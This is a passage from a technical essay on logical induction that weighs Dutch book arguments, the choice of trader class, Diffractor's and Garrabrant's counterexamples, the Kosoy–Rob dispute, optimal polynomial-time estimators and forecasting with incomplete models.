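Another approach starts with a set of possible sources, rather than a set of tests, and looks for a single predictor that does well on all of them. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor for sequences generated by any program, including programs that use random numbers. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Roughly, the predictor halves the probability of a continuation for every extra bit in the shortest program that prints the sequence with that continuation added. Its predictions are close to the true probabilities on most days once the sequence is much longer than the program that generates it. But no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so no program can make these predictions.

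Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, prove a version with time limits. Suppose a program of s bits, which may use random numbers, generates the sequence in at most t steps. Their predictor uses all the earlier symbols to assign probabilities to the next. If the sequence contains at least a constant times s/(ε²δ) symbols, then at a randomly chosen point, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability it assigns to every event is within ε of the true one. For a program of 1,000 bits, with ε and δ both at 10%, the required length is about a million symbols times the constant.

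The predictor saves time by dividing the past into two parts. A program can read the distant past as background information, and the predictor computes only how the most recent stretch might continue. If it treated the whole past as one string to continue, the calculation could take exponential time for some sources.

Even so, its running time is polynomial in t^(1/δ), which is t¹⁰ in this example. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) reports a newer version whose running time is polynomial in t and 1/δ separately. Its known proof requires a much longer sequence, of roughly n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) symbols if each symbol has n bits, or about 10¹⁴n² in the same example.

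Both versions assume that a fast program can estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given number of steps. This assumption would hold if NP problems were easy on average, but it was still unsettled when Goldberg and colleagues published their survey in October 2026. They explain that efficient prediction of this kind would rule out one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Secure cryptography depends on such functions, so the assumption is false if the usual conjectures in cryptography are true.

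If pseudorandom generators exist, no polynomial-time predictor can match the true probabilities of every polynomial-time source. A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that expands a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. To match the true probabilities, a predictor would have to learn to predict the string almost perfectly, and anyone could then use the predictor to distinguish the string from coin tosses. But a forecaster that assigns 50% to every bit passes all polynomial-time tests on the string. This is a good reason to define success by tests, since passing them can be easy even when the true probabilities are too hard to compute.

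### Choosing a class for logical induction

Computability is arguably the most natural boundary of all the limits in these theories, because it doesn't depend on a particular machine or time limit. It also works well as a basis for defining randomness, since a random sequence doesn't have to come from a program. However, a reasoner's prices must come from a program, and no computable market withstands every computable trader. Computable traders could therefore define an ideal that reasoners approach, but no actual reasoner would meet it.

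A computable market can withstand every polynomial-time trader, and polynomial time, like exponential time, doesn't depend on which ordinary kind of computer one uses. Aaronson points out that quantum computers are an important exception, because they can solve some problems in polynomial time, most famously factoring, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method on ordinary machines. A market that withstands every ordinary polynomial-time trader might therefore lose without limit to a trader with a quantum computer. Aaronson considers it an advantage that the definition is sensitive to such a large difference between machines. But if the trader class should include every bookmaker who could exist, its boundary depends partly on physics.

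The remaining answer, which seems the best of the three, is to choose the class according to what the probabilities are for, as Dwork and colleagues and Hasanhodzic and colleagues do. A medical board knows roughly how much computing its auditors can do and whether they may question the program about other patients, so it can work out how large a program it needs. It can also raise the standard later. Dwork and colleagues show that one can add more detailed information about patients and more powerful distinguishers, then keep improving the old program instead of starting again. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities by some minimum amount, so the number of corrections is limited.

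A forecaster could choose tests that are easy to pass. The forecaster that repeats the previous day's outcome has a perfect record on the one test it was designed for. The people who rely on the forecasts should therefore choose the tests, and they need to know which errors would harm them.

This answer is harder to apply to a general reasoner, which may use its probabilities for decisions that nobody can foresee. Guarding against a large class, such as the polynomial-time traders, is then a sensible precaution, because a market that withstands that class also withstands every class contained in it. But this takes a lot of computing time, and the guarantee puts no limit on how long the market may take to become reliable. If the bets and decisions that depend on a market never require more than n² steps of analysis on day n, a market that can be exploited only by traders with a limit of order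 n³ may serve just as well as a logical inductor.

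## Is resistance to exploitation the right standard of rational belief?

The choice of a trader class matters only if losing to traders is a sign of bad reasoning. That idea comes from Dutch book arguments, in which probabilities count as irrational if they permit a sure loss. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti made it central to his account of probability in 1937. Philosophers still disagree about what a sure loss proves.

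### The classical argument

Suppose two horses, Ash and Birch, run in a race with several others. A person gives Ash a 40% chance of winning and Birch 30%, but gives "Ash or Birch wins" only 60%. A bookmaker sells this person a bet on Ash for 40 cents and a bet on Birch for 30 cents, and buys from them a bet on "Ash or Birch wins" for 60 cents. Each bet pays one dollar if it wins. Whichever horse wins the race, the payouts cancel, and the person is ten cents poorer. By the Dutch book theorem, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose betting prices violate the laws of probability.

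Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the premises needed to get from this theorem to a conclusion about rationality: that a person's probabilities match the prices at which they would bet, that someone whose prices permit a Dutch book is open to a loss whatever happens, and that anyone open to such a loss is irrational. Critics accept the theorem but dispute all three premises.

Hájek adds that the argument needs a converse. If people who obeyed the laws of probability were also open to sure losses, the threat of a loss would be no reason to obey them. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the laws.

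For mathematical claims, obeying the laws of probability requires logical omniscience. A bookmaker who has seen how a coin landed can win money from someone who hasn't, but this is not a Dutch book, because the bookmaker would have lost the same bets if the coin had landed the other way. A mathematical claim could not have turned out differently. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a bookmaker who knows this can pay ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7, and the seller's loss of 90 cents counts as a sure loss.

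The classical test can also favour less reasonable prices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone forced to post odds on a claim that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood may do better with a price of 0 or 1 than with anything in between. Suppose someone has to price one-dollar bets on the value of a digit they haven't calculated. If they pick one digit at random, price it at a dollar and price the other nine at zero, they have about a one in ten chance of being right and avoiding a loss. If they price all ten digits at ten cents, they are certain to lose to an informed bookmaker, even though these prices are more reasonable for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

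### Excusing ignorance and limiting the bookmaker

Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker demand that ordinary reasoners could meet. Hacking required a person to be certain of a logical truth only once they know that it is one. Richard Pettigrew made a related proposal in 2020. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a Dutch book shows that a person is irrational only if they would lose in every world that is possible as far as they know.

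The plausible worlds of logical induction work in a similar way, because they include every assignment of true and false that the deductive process has not yet excluded. But excusing ignorance is not enough. Suppose a short program can write out a sequence of theorems, and a market prices each one at 50 cents until the process announces it and at a dollar from then on. On any given day, these prices can be free of sure losses, given what the process has announced. But the prices of unannounced theorems never reflect the pattern, however many announcements fit it, so a trader who has noticed it can buy each theorem early and gain 50 cents.

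The logical induction criterion counts this as a failure because it adds up a trader's gains over time. It can still be met because it considers only traders with limited computing time. In one respect it is stricter than the classical test, since a Dutch book must guarantee a profit, whereas a trader can exploit a market even if its gains never become certain.

The existence theorem for logical inductors plays the same role as Hájek's converse. It shows that a reasoner who loses without limit to a polynomial-time trader could have used a method that doesn't. No such theorem is possible for the class of all computable traders if the reasoner's prices must come from a program, so losing to some trader in that class is not in itself a sign of irrationality. This is a good reason to guard against a smaller class, but many smaller classes would avoid the problem.

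### The argument from good properties

Garrabrant and colleagues rest their case mainly on what follows from the criterion. They collected seventeen properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from a reasoner uncertain about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to meet only two: a program can compute the probabilities, and no one can run a Dutch book against them in practice. Ten of the others follow. These include calibration, which means that claims given a 30% chance are true about 30% of the time, as well as avoiding extreme probabilities without proof, knowing one's own beliefs, and expecting one's future beliefs to be more accurate than one's present ones.

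"Logical Induction" compares the support its criterion gets from the many desirable properties that follow from it with the support probability theory gets from the many useful laws that follow from avoiding Dutch books. The comparison has some weight, since most of these properties are decades older than logical induction and nobody chose them to suit the criterion.

The algorithm lacks some of the other properties, in one case unavoidably. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who checks more and more instances of a true general claim should become certain of the claim in the limit. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, one such claim is that no proof in it ends in a contradiction. For each n, the axioms prove that no proof of at most n characters does so, but by Gödel's theorem they don't prove the general claim. A logical inductor's price tends to a dollar only for sentences that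 the deductive process eventually establishes, so its price for the general claim does not tend to a dollar. No method can meet Gaifman's condition and also be computable and consistent in the limit, which are two other properties on the list.

The algorithm also makes inefficient use of its computing time and can't direct its effort to the questions that a decision depends on.

Many desirable properties follow from the criterion, which is good evidence that it is a compact way to require them all. This is weaker evidence that resistance to exploitation explains why they are desirable. Someone who wants calibrated probabilities can require calibration directly, without mentioning exploitation. The argument also gives no reason to choose polynomial-time traders in particular, because any class that includes the traders used in the proofs yields the same properties.

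### Why should a possible loss matter?

Most people never meet a bookmaker who is trying to bankrupt them, and can refuse to bet if they do. Hájek compares the threat to the possibility of a painful death in Venice. Only people who go to Venice can die painfully there, but that is hardly a reason to stay away. Whether a risk is worth avoiding depends on how likely the bad outcome is and how bad it would be.

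Logical induction avoids part of this objection because its definition requires the reasoner to trade with anyone at the posted prices, which philosophers call a forced betting situation. Even in such a situation, as Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara pointed out in 1979, a person may have nothing to fear from a Dutch book that only someone who knows a very complicated logical truth could construct. The logical induction criterion incorporates this point by limiting the traders' computing time.

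If a set of bets guarantees someone a loss, the opposite set, which Hájek calls a Czech book, guarantees them a gain. Similarly, in logical induction, for every trader that exploits a market there is another that places the opposite orders, takes no longer to compute, and gives the market unlimited profit at limited risk. Hájek repairs the Dutch book argument by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. People who obey the laws of probability would then also accept a sure gain when offered one, so violating the laws adds only the risk of sure losses.

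But even a real danger of losing money might show only that some beliefs are expensive to hold. David Christensen imagined a police force that tortures anyone whose beliefs violate the laws of probability. Holding such beliefs would then be unwise, but the threat of torture wouldn't make the beliefs themselves defective.

Many philosophers therefore treat the bets as a way to reveal an inconsistency. The person betting on horses values the same prospect at 70 cents when the bookmaker offers it in two parts and at 60 cents when he offers it as a whole. A market that prices a sentence at 40 cents and its double negation at 50 is inconsistent in the same way, and the trader that profits from the difference only reveals the inconsistency.

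This reading doesn't fit every case of exploitation. A person who doubts Fermat's Last Theorem because they haven't heard that Andrew Wiles proved it isn't necessarily valuing one thing in two ways. The same is true of a market that keeps pricing theorems from an easy sequence at 50 cents, which can be exploited because it has failed to learn.

Hájek's description of the fault covers both kinds of case better. The irrationality is supposed to be internal to a person's beliefs and detectable, in principle, by reasoning alone. For a reasoner with limited time, the natural version is a fault that could be detected by reasoning the person has time for. A polynomial-time trader that exploits a market is then proof that such reasoning would have detected the fault. This version would also explain why losses to slower traders don't count, because the reasoner could not have been expected to do such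 long calculations.

### Why excuse losses to slower traders?

A reasoner who has to be quick has a good excuse for being exploited. *Thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* describes logical uncertainty as the problem of making predictions under time limits that prevent one from using all one's relevant knowledge. A bookmaker with more time can then win without showing that the reasoner did anything wrong.

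A logical inductor is in the opposite position, because computing its prices takes longer than polynomial time. Suppose that a market takes 2^(n²) steps to set its prices for day n, and that it loses without limit to a trader that takes 2ⁿ steps. On day 20 the trader's calculation takes about a million steps, and the market's takes about 10¹²⁰. The market could have done the trader's calculation with almost no extra computation, so lack of time doesn't explain the loss. But the loss doesn't violate the criterion, which covers only traders that run in polynomial time.

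If the excuse is about what the reasoner had time to compute, the trader class should depend on the reasoner's computing time. It can't include every trader with as much time as the market, because a trader that can run the market's program and do a little bookkeeping always wins. The reasoner therefore needs more computing time than the traders it must withstand, but neither Hacking's demand nor the Dutch book argument determines how much more.

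Another possible excuse is that slower traders profit only from the market's delay in correcting its prices. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that a logical inductor's prices on widely spaced later days cannot be exploited by exponential-time traders. The market will therefore eventually stop making the mistakes that these traders profit from on early days. Whether this matters depends on when someone needs the answer, since a price that becomes accurate on day four billion doesn't help someone who must act on day 5.

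Exploitation also takes infinitely many trades, and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded that a perfectly rational person can be open to a Dutch book made of infinitely many bets. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can eat any finite number without penalty, but God expels her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever else she eats, but if she takes them all, she is expelled.

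The example of Eve and the apple doesn't excuse a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. Eve comes to no harm at any finite stage, whereas this market loses another 50 cents each day once the deductive process has announced the sentence. However, the criterion counts a market as exploited only if its losses are unlimited, so it permits a market that loses a billion dollars and then stops losing money.

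### Is the standard too weak?

The classical Dutch book argument was meant to show that some beliefs are irrational to hold at a given time. The logical induction criterion can't show this about any belief a reasoner holds on a particular day, because a logical inductor may be badly wrong for any finite number of days.

In an online dispute with Vanessa Kosoy, who has developed a related theory of forecasting, a critic who goes by the name Rob made this his main objection. He complained that the definition records only whether a trader can make infinite profit, not how quickly the market corrects the mistake the trader exploits. As a result, the theorems hold for one trader at a time. The market nearly learns any single pattern by some day, but there may be no day by which it has nearly learned every pattern in an infinite collection.

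Rob illustrated the problem with two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method follows the slope of the curve and usually gets close in a few steps. Trying all the fractions in an arbitrary order also gets as close as one likes eventually, but in a way that misses the point of the exercise. Rob thought that combining traders from an arbitrary list was uncomfortably similar to the second method.

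The same point applies to the algorithm. Suppose it stops adding traders after some unimaginably large number. The market then no longer withstands every polynomial-time trader, so the proofs of its properties fail. But its prices would not differ from the original algorithm's within anyone's lifetime. Rob argued that if the guarantee can disappear without any visible effect, it can't be what would make the algorithm useful.

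Kosoy first replied that long-run results are normal. A well-known theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that the opinions of two people who update on the same evidence merge under certain conditions, and it gives no rate either. Kosoy also argued that no reasoner could learn all patterns at the same speed. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for the first million days, no evidence from those days can distinguish them. People also take longer to notice complicated patterns than simple ones.

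Another participant doubted that the comparison with ordinary long-run results was fair. Those results are encouraging when the methods that have them also tend to perform well in reasonable time. There is less reason to expect this of logical induction, because no program can compute a date by which a given price will be close to its final value.

Kosoy also gave a bound on mistakes, which comes from keeping track of the finite quantities in the proof. In a forecasting version of the construction, let trader k have weight wₖ, where all the weights add up to 1, and let a budget of c dollars have weight v_c. If the trader never stands to lose as much as b dollars, its possible gains never exceed

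(Σ_c c · v_c) / (wₖ · Σ_{c>b} v_c).

When v_c is 2^(−c), the limit simplifies to 2^(b+1)/wₖ. For a trader that never risks five dollars, it is 64/wₖ dollars. The table applies this limit to a trader that gains ten cents from every mistake it bets on and never loses a bet.

| Weight of the trader | Limit on its gains (dollars) | Limit on the mistakes it can profit from |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 256 | 2,560 |
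| 1/1,024 | 65,536 | 655,360 |
| 2^(−100) | about 8 × 10³¹ | about 8 × 10³² |

As Kosoy acknowledged, this bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they end. The market could make the last of the 2,560 mistakes on any day. The bound also covers only mistakes that the trader bets on. A trader that waits for each bet to settle before making the next misses any mistakes the market makes in between, and the deductive process may take a very long time to settle a bet.

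The weights have a large effect on these numbers, which led to the question of how to order the traders. Rob contrasted the arbitrary list with structural risk minimization, a statistical method for choosing how complicated a model to fit to data. When fitting a curve, for example, one can consider straight lines first, then quadratics, then cubics, and accept a more complicated curve only if it fits enough better. Any order would eventually reach the best kind of curve given unlimited data, but when data is limited, the method works because the order runs from simple to complicated.

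Kosoy replied that one can do the same with traders by giving each a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its program. Simple traders then count the most, as simple hypotheses do in Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Favoring simplicity in either case expresses a prior belief that simple patterns are more common or more important. But program length depends on the programming language. Kosoy didn't know whether different languages would give similar logical inductors, although the choice of language makes only a limited difference in Solomonoff's theory.

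By the end, Kosoy and Rob were close to agreement. Kosoy agreed that the criterion alone is too weak, but valued the proof that it can be satisfied and expected the construction to have stronger properties that nobody had yet formulated. Rob accepted that the method of combining traders might lead to practical algorithms, and thought that results for a particular, well-chosen order would settle the question.

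Kosoy's position is reasonable as a judgement of the research, since an existence proof is often the first step towards a useful method. But Rob's objection succeeds against the criterion as a standard of rational belief. A person who learns that some prices come from a logical inductor has learned nothing about how far to trust them today. A standard that included the traders' weights would be more informative, and it would not have to require equal speed on all patterns, which Kosoy rightly called impossible.

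### An average that is more accurate but open to exploitation

Being hard to exploit is also different from being close to the truth. In *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, Garrabrant answers a question from Sam Eisenstat by showing that the average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor. The counterexample uses any logical inductor P and a second logical inductor Q that also withstands slower traders with enough time to compute P's prices.

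The markets differ on the liar sentences about P's prices. P's prices for these sentences tend to 50 cents. For Q, they are ordinary statements about another market, and Q's prices tend to a dollar for the true ones and zero for the false ones. Averaging P's and Q's prices gives the middle row of the table.

| Market | Long-run price if the sentence is true | Long-run price if it is false | Error | Can a polynomial-time trader exploit the market? |
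|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Average of P and Q | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The trader that exploits the average buys a share when the price is near 75 cents and sells one when it is near 25. It waits for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next. Every share it buys pays a dollar and every share it sells pays nothing, so each bet gains about 25 cents. After a hundred bets it has gained about 25 dollars, and it never has much more than 75 cents at risk.

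This trader can't work out for itself whether the sentences are true, but it can tell from the prices, which are above 50 cents for true sentences and below 50 cents for false ones. The gap between 25 and 75 cents is wide enough for its order to change gradually, say from selling one share at 40 cents to buying one at 60. P's prices, however, are so close to 50 cents that no polynomial-time trader can use them to tell true sentences from false ones.

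The average fails because it is underconfident. All the sentences it prices at about 75 cents are true, rather than three in four. A polynomial-time trader can find no such error in P's price of 50 cents, but that price doesn't help a reader distinguish true sentences from false ones. Similarly, if it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gives 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one is badly calibrated but much more useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

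Exploitation therefore measures how much of a market's error a trader in the class could correct, and this can be large when the total error is small. In a sense, the average deserves the criticism, because anyone who kept a record of its prices could improve them by replacing 75 cents with a dollar and 25 cents with zero. A reasoner who never notices this is wasting information. By the same standard, P's larger error is excusable because no polynomial-time trader could remove it.

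But then we can't use the criterion to choose whose opinion to rely on. For a decision that depends on one of these sentences, the average is a better guide than P, although P meets the criterion and the average doesn't. The example also makes it awkward to treat the criterion as a standard for groups, because two people who both meet it can settle their disagreements by averaging their probabilities and end up with beliefs that don't meet it.

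P's success also depends on what its traders can see. If they could read Q's prices, a very simple trader could buy a liar sentence from P at about 50 cents whenever Q's price was near a dollar and sell it whenever Q's price was near zero. P would lose without limit, even though its prices and the traders' time limit would be the same. A commenter on Garrabrant's post asks whether averages would be safe if both markets had to withstand traders that can see both sets of prices. P and Q don't meet that condition, so the counterexample doesn't answer the question.

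### Final prices that fail the test

A logical inductor's prices converge to final values that obey all the laws of probability and give every theorem a price of one dollar. A market that used these final prices from the beginning would fail the criterion, even though they seem to be the ideal that the reasoner is working towards. It would fail partly because a trader could buy false equations that the deductive process had not yet refuted. That failure might seem to result only from a slow deductive process.

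*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, by the pseudonymous Diffractor, describes a failure that doesn't depend on the process being slow. It proves that no fixed set of prices can satisfy the criterion, using sentences that the process never settles. These sentences are like statements about an infinite string of zeros and ones, such as "the string begins with 0" or "the string begins with 01". There are 2ᵐ possible beginnings of length m. Exactly one is right, so their prices must add up to a dollar, and the cheapest costs at most 1/2ᵐ dollars.

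The trader goes through all the beginnings in order of length. Each day it sells the shares it holds and spends one dollar on the next beginning. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never has more than a dollar at risk.

| Length of the beginning | Number of beginnings | Price of the cheapest (at most) | Net worth if the cheapest is right (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | $1 |
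| 3 | 8 | 1/8 | $7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 | $1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 | $1,048,575 |

The possible gains have no limit, so the trader exploits the market. These gains can all occur in a single world. If we start with the cheaper first digit and keep adding whichever next digit gives the lower price, the price at least halves each time, and in the resulting infinite string the trader's net worth reaches every level in the table's last column.

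The sentences Diffractor first proposed for the string assert that certain theories are consistent. Some of these sentences imply others, so some strings are impossible. A comment on the post replaces them with self-referential sentences that avoid this problem.

Unlike a Dutch bookmaker, this trader is not guaranteed a profit. When it spends a dollar on a beginning priced at 1/1,024 of a dollar, the market's own prices give it a 1/1,024 chance of gaining $1,023, and otherwise it loses the dollar. Its expected gain is zero. Because the market faces no sure loss, its prices are faultless by the classical standard.

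Diffractor concludes that the criterion is too strong. The criterion bans profits that are certain in every plausible world, and it also bans pricing anything much too low. The second ban makes it too strong, but that ban is also useful because it stops a market from letting the price of an unrefuted sentence fall to zero. The post therefore suggests two weaker definitions of exploitation instead of simply dropping the ban.

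One alternative standard would count a trader as exploiting the prices only if its gains are unlimited in a set of worlds with positive probability. The fixed prices would meet this standard, since the string on which the trader gets rich has probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices give positive probability to every string that a program can print, so no program can print the string on which this trader gets rich. It seems reasonable not to blame a reasoner for neglecting a possibility that no program can specify.

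The other would require the trader's net worth to tend to infinity in some world. Diffractor's trader doesn't meet this condition, because in every world it is a dollar down on most days, with occasional large gains. But a second comment sketches a trader that does. Its nth purchase is 1/2ⁿ dollars' worth of shares in a sentence of the form "φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₙ", chosen so that a share costs at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. If a choice is too expensive, the trader sells the shares back for what it paid and tries again. Its purchases cost at most a dollar in total, but each one pays at least a dollar if all the φ's are true. Fixed prices would therefore fail this weaker test as well.

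### Judging methods instead of prices

Abram Demski, another logical induction researcher, found Diffractor's result puzzling but far from damning. One might expect the state of knowledge that a reasoner is approaching to meet a good standard of rational belief. Logical inductors satisfy this expectation in another way, because they come to trust their own future prices more than their present ones.

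Demski has also described unpublished work, mostly by Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that allows a market to keep its prices fixed. A trader counts as exploiting the market only if it actually makes the money. It isn't enough to hold ever more shares that would pay out in ever less probable worlds. Demski sees no intuitive reason to prefer the original criterion to this one.

According to Demski, the choice between the two criteria matters less than it seems, because both apply to the wrong thing, a single sequence of prices relative to a single deductive process. Someone who already knew everything the process would ever output could write down prices in advance that pass the weaker test without any learning. Demski would instead evaluate a method that takes in the output of any deductive process and produces prices, and would require it to succeed whichever process it is given.

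No method that ignores the announcements can pass this universal test, even with the weaker definition of exploitation. Suppose one always prices φ at 60 cents. One deductive process announces φ on day 20, and another announces "not φ". Under the first process, a trader can buy a share every day from then on and gain 40 cents each time. Under the second, a trader can sell a share every day and gain 60 cents each time. Both traders really make the money. A fixed price of a dollar or of zero would be right under one process and wrong under the other.

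As Demski recalls the main theorem, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one for every deductive process. The weaker criterion would then admit no new universal methods. Demski allowed that the theorem might need further technical assumptions, and later summarized it as an equivalence between the two criteria for computable markets, adding that this was only roughly right. The proof is unpublished, so the exact conditions remain uncertain.

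The argument for universality doesn't depend on that theorem. A reasoner who has to learn needs a method that would have worked if the facts had been different. The standard algorithm is such a method, since it accepts any deductive process. It also seems more natural to apply the word "rational" to a method of reasoning than to an infinite table of prices, which might be right by luck or foreknowledge.

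However, the example of P and Q is still a problem. Garrabrant's construction works when P and Q come from two universal methods. The average of those methods fails for Peano arithmetic, so it isn't universal, even though its prices on P's liar sentences are closer to the truth than P's prices are. Universality also doesn't make a method learn any faster.

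## Standards proposed in its place

On P's liar sentences, a standard based on accuracy would rank the average of P and Q above P, even though P met the logical induction criterion and the average didn't. A common measure of accuracy is squared error, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. P's squared error on these sentences tends to 0.25, the average's to 0.0625 and Q's to zero.

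### Accuracy compared with rival programs

Nobody can demand zero error from a reasoner with limited computing time. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, instead demands an error that no comparable program can noticeably reduce. For each size k, a probability distribution picks a yes-or-no question x, whose correct answer f(x) is 1 or 0. A program P that runs in time polynomial in k is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if every other such program Q satisfies

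E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

Here E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power.

Kosoy's introductory example is about mental arithmetic. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers ten to one that the number is composite. About one in sixteen numbers of this size is prime. This number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the chance that it is prime by factors of 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) At those odds, betting that the number is prime is worthwhile, although the bet loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

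The table gives the average squared error of several forecasts for numbers of about this size that pass the same three checks.

| Forecast that the number is prime | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Always 0% | 0.237 |
| Always 24% | 0.181 |
| 0% if 7 divides the number, otherwise 28% | 0.171 |

The true frequency has the lowest error of any fixed forecast, but a rival that does one more division can beat it. Polynomial-time programs can test whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator for this question makes almost no errors. However, Kosoy shows that if one-way functions exist, there are some questions on which a polynomial-time program can do no better than answer 50% every time.

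Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are calibrated, their values add for mutually exclusive events, and they multiply for events that are independent in an appropriate sense. Any two optimal estimators for the same questions give nearly the same answers on average. Logical inductors need not, since P and Q differ by about 50 cents on each of P's liar sentences.

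But some questions have no optimal estimator, and P's liar sentences are among them. Suppose the only question of size k is whether the liar sentence for day k is true. At every size, either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" makes no error. An optimal estimator can't be noticeably worse than either program at any size, so it would have to be almost exactly right every time. A polynomial-time trader could then use it to bet against P and make unlimited profit, which is impossible because P is a logical inductor.

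For the same reason, one bit of advice at each size doesn't help a rival estimator, although one bit a day is enough for a trader to defeat any market. The rival with advice acts like one of two fixed programs at each size, and neither program noticeably beats an optimal estimator at any size. By contrast, a market only has to limit each trader's total gains, so a trader that always buys or always sells may still win as often as it loses.

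Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist in two broad cases, if the excess error only has to shrink on average as computing time grows. If programs may use advice whose length grows logarithmically, every family of questions has an optimal estimator, because the advice can be the best short program. No advice is needed if a fast program can generate random questions along with unbiased estimates of their answers. For example, one can multiply two random primes and ask whether the product's smaller factor ends in 3. Whoever chose the primes knows the answer, even if nobody else can find it quickly. The estimator generates many solved examples, runs every short program on them for a limited time, and uses the program with the lowest error.

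This standard still depends on a class of programs. Enlarging the class adds stronger competitors, but also more programs that might qualify as optimal. The estimator belongs to the class, so it only has to match what other programs could do with the same resources. Losing to slower programs is therefore easier to justify for the estimator than for a logical inductor, because the inductor takes longer to run than the traders it must guard against.

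### Patterns that cover only part of the data

Optimal estimators are defined for a known distribution of questions. A forecaster who watches events unfold may not know the distribution, and may understand only part of what is happening. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of a sequence of zeros and ones in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The other bits may follow any pattern, and an opponent who has seen the forecasts may choose them. A good forecaster should still learn to predict the repeats.

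An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions over the whole sequence that contains every mixture of its members. In this example, the set contains all distributions under which the repeats are certain. Another of Kosoy's examples is a noisy sensor with three possible readings, each with a probability of at least 10% every time. The model doesn't specify how the remaining 70% is divided among the readings.

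Kosoy's main theorem is that for any countable list of incomplete models (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), there is a single forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true distribution satisfies. The distribution may satisfy several models at once. For the repeating bits, the forecaster also comes to assign a high probability to the two bits of a later pair matching, before either bit is revealed.

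The proof adapts the construction of logical inductors. Each model has gamblers who bet only when the forecast conflicts with that model. If the forecaster gives a sensor reading a 4% chance, a gambler can pay four cents for a share worth at least ten cents on average if the model is right. The gambler bets only if the average gain is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk and its earlier bets are nearly settled. A fixed-point theorem then supplies forecasts at which the gamblers combined can't profit. If the forecasts kept conflicting with a true model, its gamblers would make unlimited gains at limited risk.

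This theory uses resistance to exploitation to prove that the forecaster agrees with every true model on the list, a result someone can want without caring about gamblers. But choosing the list of models takes the place of choosing a trader class. Kosoy doesn't limit anyone's computing time, so the theory has no equivalent of the choice between polynomial and exponential time, and the forecaster need not be a program.

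The theorem also doesn't say how quickly the forecaster learns. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves a bound of the kind that Kosoy had expected in the dispute with Rob. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn the repeating bits, although a corrected version succeeds. Kusum gives the predictor and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that bounded oracle induction also uses. The predictor is built so that, for every hypothesis ν in its class and every finite sequence,

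predictor's probability ≥ 2^(−L) · ν's probability,

where L is roughly the number of bits needed to describe ν.

This seems to cover only hypotheses that predict every bit. Kusum solves this by letting a hypothesis copy the predictor wherever the incomplete model makes no prediction. For the repeating bits, ν gives each repeat a probability of 1 and copies the predictor's probabilities for all other bits. The copied probabilities cancel in the inequality, so if L is 20, the product of the predictor's probabilities for the repeats must stay above 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Each time the predictor gives a repeat 50% or less, this product at least halves. That can happen at most 20 times, however long the sequence is, though the last time may come very late.

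The trick requires the class to contain hypotheses that consult the predictor. With an ordinary oracle, such as one that answers questions about halting, the best predictor belongs to its own class, but a program with that oracle can't in general compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit to a chosen accuracy. It can only produce guesses that eventually approach them, with no guarantee of how close any one guess is, so hypotheses can't simply consult the predictor. A program with a stronger oracle can compute these probabilities, but the stronger oracle also enlarges the class, and the best predictor for the larger class has the same problem. A reflective oracle avoids this. Kusum constructs a predictor whose class consists of exactly the hypotheses that a program can compute from the predictor's predictions. That class needs no separate time limit, which makes it less arbitrary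 than the class of polynomial-time traders. But it depends on a particular reflective oracle, and the predictor isn't an ordinary program.

### Choices instead of prices

The truth of a sentence settles a trader's bet on it, whatever price the market set. But in most decisions, people see only the result of the option they took. If they wrongly believe that a restaurant is bad, they never go there, and nothing corrects the belief.

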